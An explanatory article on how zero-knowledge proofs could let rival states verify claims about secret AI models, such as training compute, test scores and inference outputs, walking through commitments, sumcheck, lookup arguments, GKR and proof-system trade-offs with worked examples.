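# Zero-knowledge proofs of machine learning training and inference for verification between rival states

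## What is a zero-knowledge proof about a machine learning model, and why would a state want one?

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic protocol in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. In machine learning, the statement is usually about a computation that is partly secret. It might be that a particular answer came from a particular model, or that a training run used no more than a certain amount of computing. Research on such proofs is much more recent. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 representative studies published between June 2017 and August 2025. This literature usually assumes a commercial setting, in which a customer rents AI from a cloud company and wants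 to know that the company ran the model it advertised. Between rival states, the prover is the state or laboratory that runs the AI. The verifier is a government that suspects the prover of cheating, while the prover suspects that any inspection is a cover for theft.

A toy example shows how someone can prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. Two balls are identical except that one is red and the other green, and the verifier is colour-blind. To show that the colours differ, the prover gives both balls to the verifier, who hides them, randomly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. The prover then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. The verifier never learns which ball is red. Proofs about neural networks need much more complex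 mathematics, but they also rely on random questions that a cheating prover cannot predict.

### Commitments and Merkle roots

Even if the model is secret, the two sides have to agree on which model a proof concerns. They do this with a commitment, a short value that the prover computes from the model's file and publishes beforehand. A commitment is useful because it is hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the file, and binding, meaning that the prover cannot later claim that it came from a different file (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*).

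Many commitments rest on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string. SHA-256, a common hash function, outputs 32 bytes. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, gives the size of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B as about 810 gigabytes, roughly 25 billion times the size of its hash. A bare hash is binding but not fully hiding, since anyone who guesses the file can check the guess by hashing it. Hiding schemes therefore mix in a secret random number.

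A Merkle root lets the prover show that one item belongs to a committed file without revealing the rest, which a single hash of the whole file would not allow. The prover cuts the file into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, is left. To open one piece later, the prover reveals it and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. For a billion pieces, the path has about 30 steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that a developer publish, before training starts, Merkle roots of the training data and of the model's initial state, along with a hash of the training specification. The developer could then prove in zero knowledge that a given piece of text belongs to the committed data, so the verifier never sees the text.

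### What the proof guarantees

Cryptographers define a zero-knowledge proof by three properties, for which Balan and colleagues give plain definitions, and practical systems usually add succinctness.

Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince an honest verifier of a true statement. So if a state ran its secret model exactly as it declared, the protocol itself will not cause it to fail the check.

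Soundness protects the verifying state. A false statement passes only with negligible probability, so a state that commits to one model and secretly runs another cannot produce a valid proof. Most systems in use guarantee this only against a prover without enough computing power to break the underlying hash function or solve some other problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Such systems are strictly called "arguments", though the literature mostly calls them proofs too.

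Zero knowledge means that the exchange reveals nothing except that the statement is true, so a rival can collect many proofs about a secret model without getting any closer to its contents. Proof systems do not have this property automatically. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving the outputs of language models, leaves it out of its main proof and is meant for models whose contents are already public. *Sable* estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model, a number that a model in daily use would soon reach. Zero knowledge does not hide the statement itself, so if the statement includes the model's answer, the verifier can read that answer.

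Succinctness means that the proof is short and quick to check, however large the computation was. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a proof of under 200 kilobytes for one run of a model whose parameters would take up 26 gigabytes at two bytes each. Checking a proof takes between milliseconds and seconds, so the verifying state doesn't need a data centre. Making the proof takes far more computation. A succinct zero-knowledge proof that requires no back-and-forth between prover and verifier is called a zkSNARK. Any number of verifiers can check the same zkSNARK, which would suit an agreement with many members.

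### Parameters, tokens and training steps

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a forward pass, the computer turns the input tokens into lists of numbers. In each of the model's layers, it multiplies these by large tables of weights and applies simple non-linear functions in between. The result is a probability for every possible next token. To write an answer, the computer picks a token, adds it to the input and runs another forward pass, repeating this until the answer is complete.

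Training sets the weights, which usually start out random. In each training step, the computer takes a batch of text, does a forward pass and measures how badly the model predicted the tokens that came next. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error. A rule called the optimiser uses this to adjust each weight slightly in a direction meant to reduce the error. A frontier run, which produces one of the most capable models of its day, repeats this step a very large number of times.

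The usual measure of all this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. In a forward pass each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, and backpropagation costs about twice as much again. That gives a common rule of thumb for the compute *C* of a training run with *N* parameters and *D* tokens:

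*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs for training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. By the rule, that corresponds to 15 to 16 trillion tokens of text.

Llama 3.1 is a dense model, so every token passes through every weight. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component that selects a few of them for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion, according to *Sable*. It is almost the same size as Llama 3.1, but a forward pass takes about 4 percent as many operations per token. The *N* in the rule of thumb must therefore be the number of parameters in use, and a rival can infer little from the size of a committed file about how much computing went into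 it. A commitment to Maverick must still cover all 400.7 billion parameters.

### Four claims a state might prove

Rules on AI are ultimately statements about models, data and computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives as examples that a model's training took fewer than a set number of operations, or that the model scores below a set level on a test of dangerous abilities. A proof can show only whether a state followed such a rule as written. The paper adds that someone still has to work out whether the rules address the danger.

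The easiest claim to prove is that a given output came from the committed model. In symbols, the prover shows that it knows weights θ for which

commit(θ) = *c* and *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) = *y*

where *c* is the published commitment, *x* the input, *y* the output and *f* the model's forward pass. The verifier sees *c*, *x* and *y*, while θ stays secret, as do all the intermediate results. This is a proof of inference. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic described a system of this type, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions compliance with "AI pacing requirements", rules on how fast AI may advance, among the possible uses. On its own a proof of inference establishes little that a rival cares about, because the committed model could be anything. It becomes useful when the same commitment turns up in a second proof, for instance one about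 a safety test: the rival then knows that the model in service is the model that took the test.

A test score is a claim about many outputs. The prover shows that the committed model gets the stated score on a declared set of questions under an agreed marking scheme. Peng and colleagues call this verifiable testing. The proof must cover at least one forward pass per question and show that the answers were marked correctly. The weights stay secret here too, and the individual answers can as well. Keeping the answers secret matters when a test measures how much a model helps with building a biological weapon, since neither side wants to circulate answers that would help someone build one. The marking scheme has to be something a computer can carry out, because only computations can be proved this way.

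Proving how a model was trained is harder. In a proof of training, the prover shows that the committed model resulted from a declared procedure on a committed dataset. Under the definition in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025), the proof reveals nothing more about the model or the data. The direct method is to prove each training step in turn, including backpropagation. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), works step by step and does not require the number of steps to be known in advance. Secrecy is harder to preserve than in a proof of inference, because the verifier must know what procedure the prover claims to have followed, and a laboratory's design choices can be as valuable as its data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to keep the training specification private as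 well and publish only its hash, but they concede that a verifier could still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate scale.

The most demanding claim is that a whole run stayed under a compute limit. The counting itself is trivial. In the same proposal each step's proof carries a running total,

*F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 1) + *F*<sub>step</sub>(*t*), with *F*(*t*) ≤ *F*<sub>max</sub>

so that enforcing the limit costs one extra addition and one comparison per step. The limit and the running total are public, while data, weights and specification stay secret. The difficulty lies in coverage. A test score concerns one finished model, but a compute total is only as good as its least honest step, and limits of this kind apply to the largest runs in the world. The proof also covers only the run that the state declared, and cannot rule out another one elsewhere.

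### Rules that rest on the developer's word

Some laws already use compute thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities", and so as posing systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs, unless the developer successfully argues otherwise. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still gives that figure in the text as amended in July 2026. Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the EU threshold. A 2023 US executive order used a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

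The developer supplies this number. A company whose model crosses the European threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, and must include information showing that the model crosses it, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. If the company does not notify it, the Commission can classify the model itself, but only once it learns that the model exists. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 when the true figure is 3 × 10^25, the Commission cannot tell from the figure alone that it is false. This may be tolerable inside the EU, where the Commission can investigate and impose penalties. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* holds that self-reporting is no substitute for outside verification, even for domestic rules.

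The arrangement breaks down between rivals. A state that keeps to the limits while its rival secretly breaks them is worse off than if it had never signed, so Baker and colleagues expect states to refuse limits on their own AI unless they can check the other side. Checking by inspecting the other side's models and training records would expose them to theft. Inspectors can count missiles at a base without taking any, but a model's weights are a file, and anyone with full access to it can leave with a working copy. Training data and code are just as easy to copy. The UN board calls the general problem a "transparency-security tradeoff", and notes that even the location or capacity of a data centre may reveal something sensitive. A zero-knowledge proof is attractive because it would let a rival check a claim about the weights without receiving them.

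No agreement between the United States and China yet calls for such proofs. A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk, would have the two countries lead a coalition to cap the scale of training. Verification is central to the draft because the parties do not trust each other. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Official talks on AI safety came out of the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026, though Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes them as vulnerable to disputes over access,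 verification and security. The closest thing to a shared view from both countries is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers published on 24 November 2026. It presents verification by proof, human oversight and checks built into infrastructure as complementary approaches, and cautions that the available mechanisms differ in maturity.

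## How is a neural network's computation turned into a proof?

A neural network computes with fractions and applies functions such as exponentials and square roots between its matrix multiplications, but a proof system's equations can contain only whole numbers, additions and multiplications. The prover therefore first rewrites the network as whole-number equations and then proves that all of them hold. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) describe what they believe was the first proof system designed specifically for large language models, which they ran on models of up to 13 billion parameters. It is a useful example because it includes almost every step of the process.

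### From fractions to whole numbers

The whole numbers belong to a finite field, which for a prime number *p* is the set of whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, with arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 is 13. The number 96 serves as −1, because adding 1 to it gives 0. Division also works, and 1/3 is 65 because 3 × 65 is 195, which is 1 more than 2 × 97. The field in zkLLM has about 2^254 elements. This is so large that the network's numbers don't wrap round by accident, and a cheating prover has practically no chance of guessing an element that the verifier picks at random.

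Quantisation turns the weights into elements of this field. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, a system for proving the outputs of models like OpenAI's early GPT-2, represent a real number *x* by an integer *q*, where

*x* = *S*(*q* − *z*)

Here *S* is a scale and *z* is the integer that stands for zero. Sun and colleagues use a scaling factor of 2^16, or 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768 and 0.25 becomes 16,384. Their product is 536,870,912, which is 65,536 times too large, because the correct answer, 0.125, should be 8,192. The prover therefore has to divide by the scaling factor and round after a multiplication. Rounding is neither an addition nor a multiplication, so it needs a separate proof.

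Rounding every number also makes the model slightly worse. Sun and colleagues found that it raised the perplexity of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 6.520 to 6.528, a negligible loss of quality (lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better). The integer model also differs slightly from the one that runs on real chips, which use floating-point arithmetic that these checks cannot handle directly.

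### Layers as constraints

When a layer multiplies its inputs by its table, or matrix, of weights, each number in the result is a sum of products, such as

*y* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub>

and each such equation is a constraint on numbers that the prover keeps secret. Many general-purpose zkSNARKs use a format called a rank-1 constraint system, which allows one multiplication per constraint. In this format the product of two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes 4,096^3 constraints, or about 69 billion. A language model performs hundreds of matrix products in a single forward pass. Peng and colleagues note that many systems for neural networks use sumcheck instead, which suits computations arranged in layers. With sumcheck the prover can treat a whole matrix product as one statement.

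The verifier has to know which equations it is checking, so Sun and colleagues assume that the model's structure is public, including the number of layers and the size of each matrix, and hide only the weights. That is reasonable for an open model whose developer has published a technical report. A laboratory that keeps its architecture secret would have to reveal part of it to a rival before making any proof.

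### Freivalds' check

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check a matrix product without redoing it. To check a claim that *C* = *AB*, the verifier picks a random list of numbers *r*, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. If the claim is true, the two results always match.

Take these matrices, with all arithmetic modulo 97:

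| *A* | *B* | *C* = *AB* |
|---|---|---|
| 1  2 | 5  6 | 19  22 |
| 3  4 | 7  8 | 43  50 |

Let *r* be (3, 5). Then *Br* is (45, 61), and *A*(*Br*) is (167, 379), which is (70, 88) modulo 97. *Cr* is also (70, 88) modulo 97. Suppose the prover changes the 50 in *C* to 51. The second number in *Cr* becomes 43 × 3 + 51 × 5 = 384, which is 93 modulo 97 instead of 88, so the check detects the error. The check would have missed it only if the second number in *r* had been 0, which has a probability of 1/97 for a random *r*. In a field of 2^254 elements, the probability is 1 in 2^254.

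The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Freivalds' check multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers three times. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, that takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to compute the full product by the ordinary method.

But the verifier needs all three matrices to run Freivalds' check. One of them contains the secret weights, and *C* is an intermediate result that would help a rival work them out. Even if secrecy didn't matter, sending every intermediate matrix would take a lot of data. The sumcheck protocol also tests at a random point, but the prover doesn't have to send the matrices.

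### Sumcheck, round by round

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published the sumcheck protocol in 1992. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of a very large sum, even though the verifier adds up almost none of its terms. For example, suppose the prover claims that multiplying the lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8) entry by entry and adding the results gives 70.

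The four positions in each list can be numbered in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11. If *x* is the first digit and *y* the second, the formula 1 + 2*x* + *y* gives the entries of the first list, and 5 + 2*x* + *y* gives those of the second. Mathematicians call such a formula the multilinear extension of the list. Every list has exactly one, and it also has a value at points that match no position: at *x* = 10 and *y* = 4, the first formula gives 25. The prover's claim is now that

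(1 + 2*x* + *y*)(5 + 2*x* + *y*)

adds up to 70 over the four combinations of 0 and 1.

In the first round, the prover adds up over *y* only, leaves *x* as a variable, and sends the resulting polynomial:

*s*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) = 17 + 28*x* + 8*x*²

The verifier checks that *s*<sub>1</sub>(0) + *s*<sub>1</sub>(1) = 17 + 53 = 70. It doesn't know yet whether *s*<sub>1</sub> is the right polynomial, so it picks a random value for *x*, say 10, and computes *s*<sub>1</sub>(10), which is 30 modulo 97. The prover must now show that 30 is the correct sum when *x* is 10, a claim with one fewer variable.

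In the second round, the prover puts 10 in place of *x* and sends what remains:

*s*<sub>2</sub>(*y*) = 40 + 46*y* + *y*²

The verifier checks that *s*<sub>2</sub>(0) + *s*<sub>2</sub>(1) is 30. The values are 40 and 87, which add up to 127, or 30 modulo 97. The verifier then picks a random value for *y*, say 4, and finds that *s*<sub>2</sub>(4) is 46. No variables are left, so the verifier can compare this with the product of the two original formulas at (10, 4). The formulas give 25 and 29, whose product is 725, or 46 modulo 97.

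A prover that claims 71 instead has to send a false polynomial in the first round, because the true one adds up to 70. It might send 17 + 29*x* + 8*x*². At *x* = 10 this gives 40, while the true value is 30, so the prover enters the second round with another false claim. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so in each round the random number has at most a 2 in 97 chance of turning the prover's false claim into a true one. If this happens in neither round, the verifier detects the false claim in the final comparison. The probability that the prover escapes detection over two rounds is at most 4/97, and in a field of 2^254 elements it is negligible even after thousands of rounds.

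Each round halves the number of remaining terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds and a sum of a billion takes 30. The prover sends only three numbers in each round.

For a matrix product, the verifier first picks two random points, *u* for the rows and *v* for the columns. Writing Ã, B̃ and C̃ for the multilinear extensions of the three matrices, the prover has to show that

C̃(*u*, *v*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> Ã(*u*, *i*) B̃(*i*, *v*)

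Choosing *u* combines all the rows of *A* into a single row, and choosing *v* combines all the columns of *B* into a single column. Checking the whole product then reduces to checking one sum like the one in the example. If even one entry of *C* is wrong, C̃ changes at almost every point, so a check at random *u* and *v* will almost certainly detect the error.

After computing the product, the prover needs only about one pass through each matrix for the blending. For square matrices, this extra work grows with the square of their width, while ordinary multiplication grows with the cube. Qu and colleagues found that blending accounts for most of the extra work, and they cut it by almost a factor of ten, partly by exploiting the small size of quantised entries. Each field operation still takes much longer than a low-precision multiplication on a chip, so the prover's actual overhead is larger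 than one would estimate by counting operations.

### Nonlinear functions and lookup arguments

Neural networks apply other functions between their matrix products, because a series of matrix products alone would be no more powerful than a single one. An activation function changes each number separately. The simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0, while recent language models use smoother ones called GELU and SwiGLU. Normalisation divides a list of numbers by their spread, which requires a square root. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, using exponentials and a division.

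Activation functions are hard to express as equations in a finite field. Even ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, is a problem because the field has no natural order. Modulo 97, for example, the number 96 is both the largest element and −1. A polynomial could in principle match ReLU on all 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs, but it would need a degree of more than 32,000 because it would have to be 0 at more than 32,000 of those inputs. Some early systems replaced the activation function with a simple polynomial such as squaring, so their proofs were about a different kind of network. Others broke each number in every layer into bits, which added dozens of constraints per number.

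Qu and colleagues avoid much of this by having the prover supply the answer and the verifier check it, which is often far easier than computing it with equations. To prove that 17 divided by 5 is 3 when rounded down, the prover supplies the quotient 3 and the remainder 2. The verifier checks that 17 = 5 × 3 + 2 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 4 (a range check). Square roots work similarly. According to Qu and colleagues, some earlier systems needed thousands of relations for one division or exponential, whereas a division now takes only one range check.

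For range checks and exponentials, the prover uses a lookup argument, which proves that every number in a secret list appears in a public table. To show that remainders lie between 0 and 4, the prover shows that they are all in the table 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. For an exponential, the table lists each possible input next to its output.

The version in zkLLM, called tlookup, depends on an identity between two sums of fractions. Let *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the secret numbers, and *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub> and so on the entries of the table. All the secret numbers appear in the table exactly when there are numbers *m*<sub>j</sub> for which

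Σ<sub>i</sub> 1 / (*X* + *s*<sub>i</sub>) = Σ<sub>j</sub> *m*<sub>j</sub> / (*X* + *t*<sub>j</sub>)

holds as an identity in *X*. An honest prover finds *m*<sub>j</sub> by counting how often the *j*th table entry occurs in the secret list. With the table (0, 1, 2, 3) and the secret list (1, 3, 3, 0), the counts are 1, 1, 0 and 2, and both sides contain the same fractions. If the secret list also contained a 5, the left side would have the fraction 1/(*X* + 5), which no choice of counts could produce on the right.

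The protocol tests this identity at one random point. First the prover commits to the secret list and the counts. Then the verifier sends a random number β to use for *X*. The prover computes all the fractions, commits to them, and uses a single sumcheck to show that they are correct and that the two sums are equal. The prover must commit to the counts before learning β, because otherwise it could pick false counts that made the two sums agree at that point. With this order, its chance of cheating successfully is roughly the size of the table times the length of the list, divided by the size of the field. For a table of 65,536 entries and a list of a billion numbers, that is about 1 in 2^208.

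Many earlier lookup arguments had to process the list in sequence. Sun and colleagues designed tlookup to process all the entries at once on a graphics processor, which AI developers already have. *VeriLoRA* (2025) applies the same sum of fractions to fine-tuning, where the prover must also account for the gradients that adjust the weights.

To prove a function, the prover needs to show that each input and output belong to the same row of a table. The verifier picks another random number α, and the prover looks up the combination *x* + α*f*(*x*) in a table of the same combinations. The difficulty then is the size of the table. ReLU in zkLLM also has to undo the scaling from the preceding multiplication, so a single table with a 16-bit result and a 16-bit remainder would need 2^32 rows, more than 4 billion. Sun and colleagues instead split each input into a quotient and a remainder,

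*Z* = 65,536 × *Z*′ + *R*

and use one table to apply ReLU to *Z*′ and another to check the range of *R*. Together the two have about 131,000 rows.

Qu and colleagues use a lookup argument called Lasso, which splits regular tables in a similar way. A range check on 32-bit numbers becomes two lookups in tables of 65,536 entries, and neither side has to write out the full table.

### Attention and softmax in zkLLM

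Splitting the input this way isn't enough for softmax, which language models use in every attention layer. Attention is the part of a model that lets each token draw on the other tokens in the text. The model compares a list of numbers for one token, its query, with a list for each other token, its key, and gets a score for every pair. Softmax turns one token's scores *z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub>, … into weights:

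softmax(*z*)<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>)

The model then uses these to take a weighted average of a third set of lists, the values. Every output depends on all the scores in its row. For texts of 2,048 tokens, the length Sun and colleagues tested, a table of every possible row would need 2^2048 entries even if each score could take only two values.

Their protocol for attention, zkAttn, gets round this in five steps:

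1. The prover computes the scores by multiplying the queries by the keys, and proves this matrix product by sumcheck.
2. It subtracts the same number, ẑ, from every score in a row. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the result of softmax. The prover chooses ẑ so that the exponentials of the shifted scores already add up to 1, which removes the division. For the scores 2 and 0, ẑ is about 2.127, and exp(−0.127) and exp(−2.127) are about 0.88 and 0.12.
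3. It splits each shifted score into digits. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so exp(−2.127) equals exp(−2) × exp(−0.1) × exp(−0.02) × exp(−0.007). Each digit has its own small table, and the prover multiplies the results.
4. It proves that each row adds up to 1, apart from rounding. It never has to prove how it calculated ẑ, which would require a logarithm. If ẑ were wrong, every weight in the row would be too large or too small by the same factor, and so would the total.
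5. It multiplies the weights by the values and proves this second matrix product by sumcheck.

In their experiments, Sun and colleagues split each shifted score into five digits in base 65,536, so five tables of 65,536 rows cover 2^80 possible inputs. The three lowest digits contribute so little to the score that their exponentials are almost exactly 1, so the prover only shows that they lie in the right range.

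The same protocol covers GELU and SwiGLU, the activation functions in recent models, because both depend on the sigmoid function. The sigmoid of *z* is the first output of softmax applied to the two scores *z* and 0. For normalisation, the prover uses one lookup to scale the number down and a second for the inverse square root.

The proof covers an approximation of the model's computation. The tables contain rounded values, and the test in step 4 accepts any row whose total is close enough to 1. Sun and colleagues put the total error in the output at about 0.01, which they compare to the rounding error of the 16-bit floating-point numbers that language models commonly use. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses 16-bit tables for softmax, GELU and normalisation, and reports an increase in perplexity of less than 0.0001 across six combinations of models and datasets. These figures assume that the prover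 is honest. Because a dishonest prover could choose any result within the tolerance, the two sides would have to agree on its size.

### Linking the layers

If each layer were proved separately, a cheating prover could feed the second layer numbers that the first never produced. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a protocol in 2008, known as GKR after their initials, that prevents this by working backwards from the output. The prover states the output, and the verifier picks a random point of its multilinear extension. Sumcheck then reduces the claim about that point to a claim about a random point in the layer before. This repeats until the only remaining claim is about the input.

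In GKR the computation is a circuit of gates, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers from the layer before. With layers counted from the output, let *W*<sub>i</sub>(*z*) be the value of gate *z* in layer *i*. Then

*W*<sub>i</sub>(*z*) = Σ<sub>b,c</sub> [ add<sub>i</sub>(*z*, *b*, *c*) (*W*<sub>i+1</sub>(*b*) + *W*<sub>i+1</sub>(*c*)) + mult<sub>i</sub>(*z*, *b*, *c*) *W*<sub>i+1</sub>(*b*) *W*<sub>i+1</sub>(*c*) ]

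The function add<sub>i</sub> is 1 if gate *z* adds the values of gates *b* and *c*, and 0 otherwise, and mult<sub>i</sub> does the same for multiplication. Both functions describe only the wiring, which is public. The right-hand side is a large sum, so sumcheck applies to the multilinear extensions of these functions. Sumcheck ends with claims about *W*<sub>i+1</sub> at two random points. The prover then sends the values of *W*<sub>i+1</sub> along the line through both points, and the verifier picks one random point on that line for the next layer.

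The random point can lie almost anywhere in the field, and the value there depends on every gate in the layer. Changing a single gate changes nearly all such values, so this check can catch errors that an audit of one randomly chosen gate per layer would mostly miss.

The original protocol is awkward for neural networks because each layer can read only from the layer before it. Weights for the fiftieth layer would have to pass through the 49 layers before it. Qu and colleagues therefore use a variant in which any layer can read directly from the input, which includes the weights.

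Nonlinear functions interrupt the chain, since no addition or multiplication connects their inputs to their outputs. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, a system for proving training, repair it for ReLU by having the prover commit to the absolute value |*Z*| of each input and to a sign *s*, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Two equations then restore the connection:

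*Z* = |*Z*| × (2*s* − 1) and ReLU(*Z*) = |*Z*| × *s*

The extra commitments also free the prover from going through the layers in order, because each layer now starts and ends with committed numbers. The prover can stack similar matrix products from different layers or training steps and prove them all with one sumcheck. Stacking a thousand products adds only about ten rounds.

Long answers are harder to prove because the model runs once for every new token and reuses earlier results. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the finished sequence of tokens is correct without reproducing the whole generation process inside the circuit. Gailly and colleagues describe it as the first system to prove full inference efficiently for every token of an answer. They say zkGPT covered a single token and zkLLM concentrated on components such as softmax, but Sun and colleagues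 present zkLLM as proving the entire inference process for a given prompt.

### Committing to weights and activations

At the end of a sumcheck, the verifier needs the value of each multilinear extension at one random point. In the example with short lists, it could calculate that (1, 2, 3, 4) gives 25 at the point (10, 4), but it cannot do this when the weights are secret. A Merkle root wouldn't help by itself, because it lets the prover reveal individual entries, while the value at a random point depends on all of them.

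A polynomial commitment lets the prover commit to the whole list once and later give the value of its multilinear extension at any point the verifier chooses, with a short proof that the value is correct. The verifier learns that value and nothing else about the list. zkLLM uses the Hyrax scheme, which builds on the Pedersen commitment. In a Pedersen commitment, each position in the list has its own public point on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. The prover multiplies each point by the number in that position, adds up the results, and adds a random multiple of one more point to hide the list. To find a different list with the same commitment, a cheating prover would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer.

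Hyrax arranges a list of *D* numbers in a square and commits to each row, so the commitment grows with √*D*. For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues report a commitment of 11 megabytes. The prover makes the commitment once and can reuse it in every later proof about the same model.

Activations, the intermediate results of a forward pass, change with every input, so the prover has to make new commitments each time, though not to every activation. Sumcheck connects the numbers inside a matrix product without commitments, but the lookups need commitments to the inputs and outputs of nonlinear functions and to the counts and fractions. Every extra digit in zkAttn therefore adds to the prover's work.

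Ordinary sumcheck also leaks information. In the example, the verifier learned from the first polynomial that the first two products add up to 17. Zero-knowledge versions hide such values with random numbers or commitments, and Sun and colleagues describe the added overhead as negligible.

### Removing the back-and-forth

So far the verifier has had to take part in every round, because the prover must not know the random numbers in advance. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to avoid this in 1986. The prover applies a hash function to everything it has sent up to that point and uses the output as the verifier's random number. If the prover changes an earlier message to suit the number, the number changes too. The prover can therefore complete all the rounds alone and publish the proof as a single file, which anyone can check by recomputing the hashes.

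Without a live verifier, a cheating prover can retry as often as it likes. In arithmetic modulo 97, it could vary an irrelevant detail until the hash gave a number that let a false proof pass, which might take a few dozen attempts. In a field of 2^254 elements, this would take far too many attempts to be practical. The programmer must also include every earlier message in the hash, because otherwise a prover may be able to choose an omitted message after it knows the random number.

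Cryptographers can prove that the method is safe if the hash function behaves like a perfectly random function, but no real hash function does. According to *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025), the only protocols previously known to fail with a real hash function were artificial ones designed to fail. The paper shows that the method can also fail for a standard protocol based on GKR. The attack depends on a specially constructed circuit, so it doesn't mean that anyone can forge a proof about an ordinary language model, but it does mean that a rival shouldn't accept a circuit that the prover wrote alone.

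Two states could also keep the interaction and have the verifying state send its own random numbers. A third country couldn't rely on the record, though, because it couldn't tell whether the two had agreed on the numbers beforehand. Some proof systems have to be interactive. Qu and colleagues compare zkGPT, whose proof is a single 101-kilobyte file, with systems based on a technique called vector oblivious linear evaluation, which cannot use the Fiat-Shamir method and require the two sides to exchange gigabytes of data.

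### Families of proof system

The same equations can be used in very different proof systems. Peng and colleagues describe a typical system as three algorithms, which respectively generate public keys for a given circuit, make the proof and check it. Some systems require a trusted set-up, in which the first algorithm uses secret random numbers and anyone who keeps them can later forge proofs.

| Family | Set-up | Proof size | Prover cost |
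|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve, with trusted set-up (Groth16, Plonk with KZG commitments) | Secret numbers that someone must destroy; Groth16 needs new ones for each circuit | Under 200 bytes for Groth16, up to several kilobytes for the others | High: costly curve operations for each constraint |
| Elliptic-curve, with sumcheck (zkLLM) | Public random values only | 188 kilobytes for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters | In proportion to the size of the data; low for matrix products |
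| Hash-based (Winterfell, Plonky2) | A public hash function only | Usually tens to hundreds of kilobytes | Lower per constraint, but heavy use of memory |
| zkVM | Depends on the system inside it | Depends on the system inside it | Highest: many constraints for each machine instruction |

Proof size matters most on a blockchain, where every byte costs money. *Sumcheck, MLEs and GKR* suggests that this is why developers long neglected sumcheck, whose proofs are not especially small. It also points out that a larger proof can be compressed by using Groth16 to prove that it passes verification. For two governments, the difference between 200 bytes and 200 kilobytes hardly matters, and the prover's running time matters much more. Sumcheck does well on running time. ChainSafe, a blockchain software company, reports that for matrix multiplication a GKR prover can be less than ten times slower than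 a program that only evaluates the circuit.

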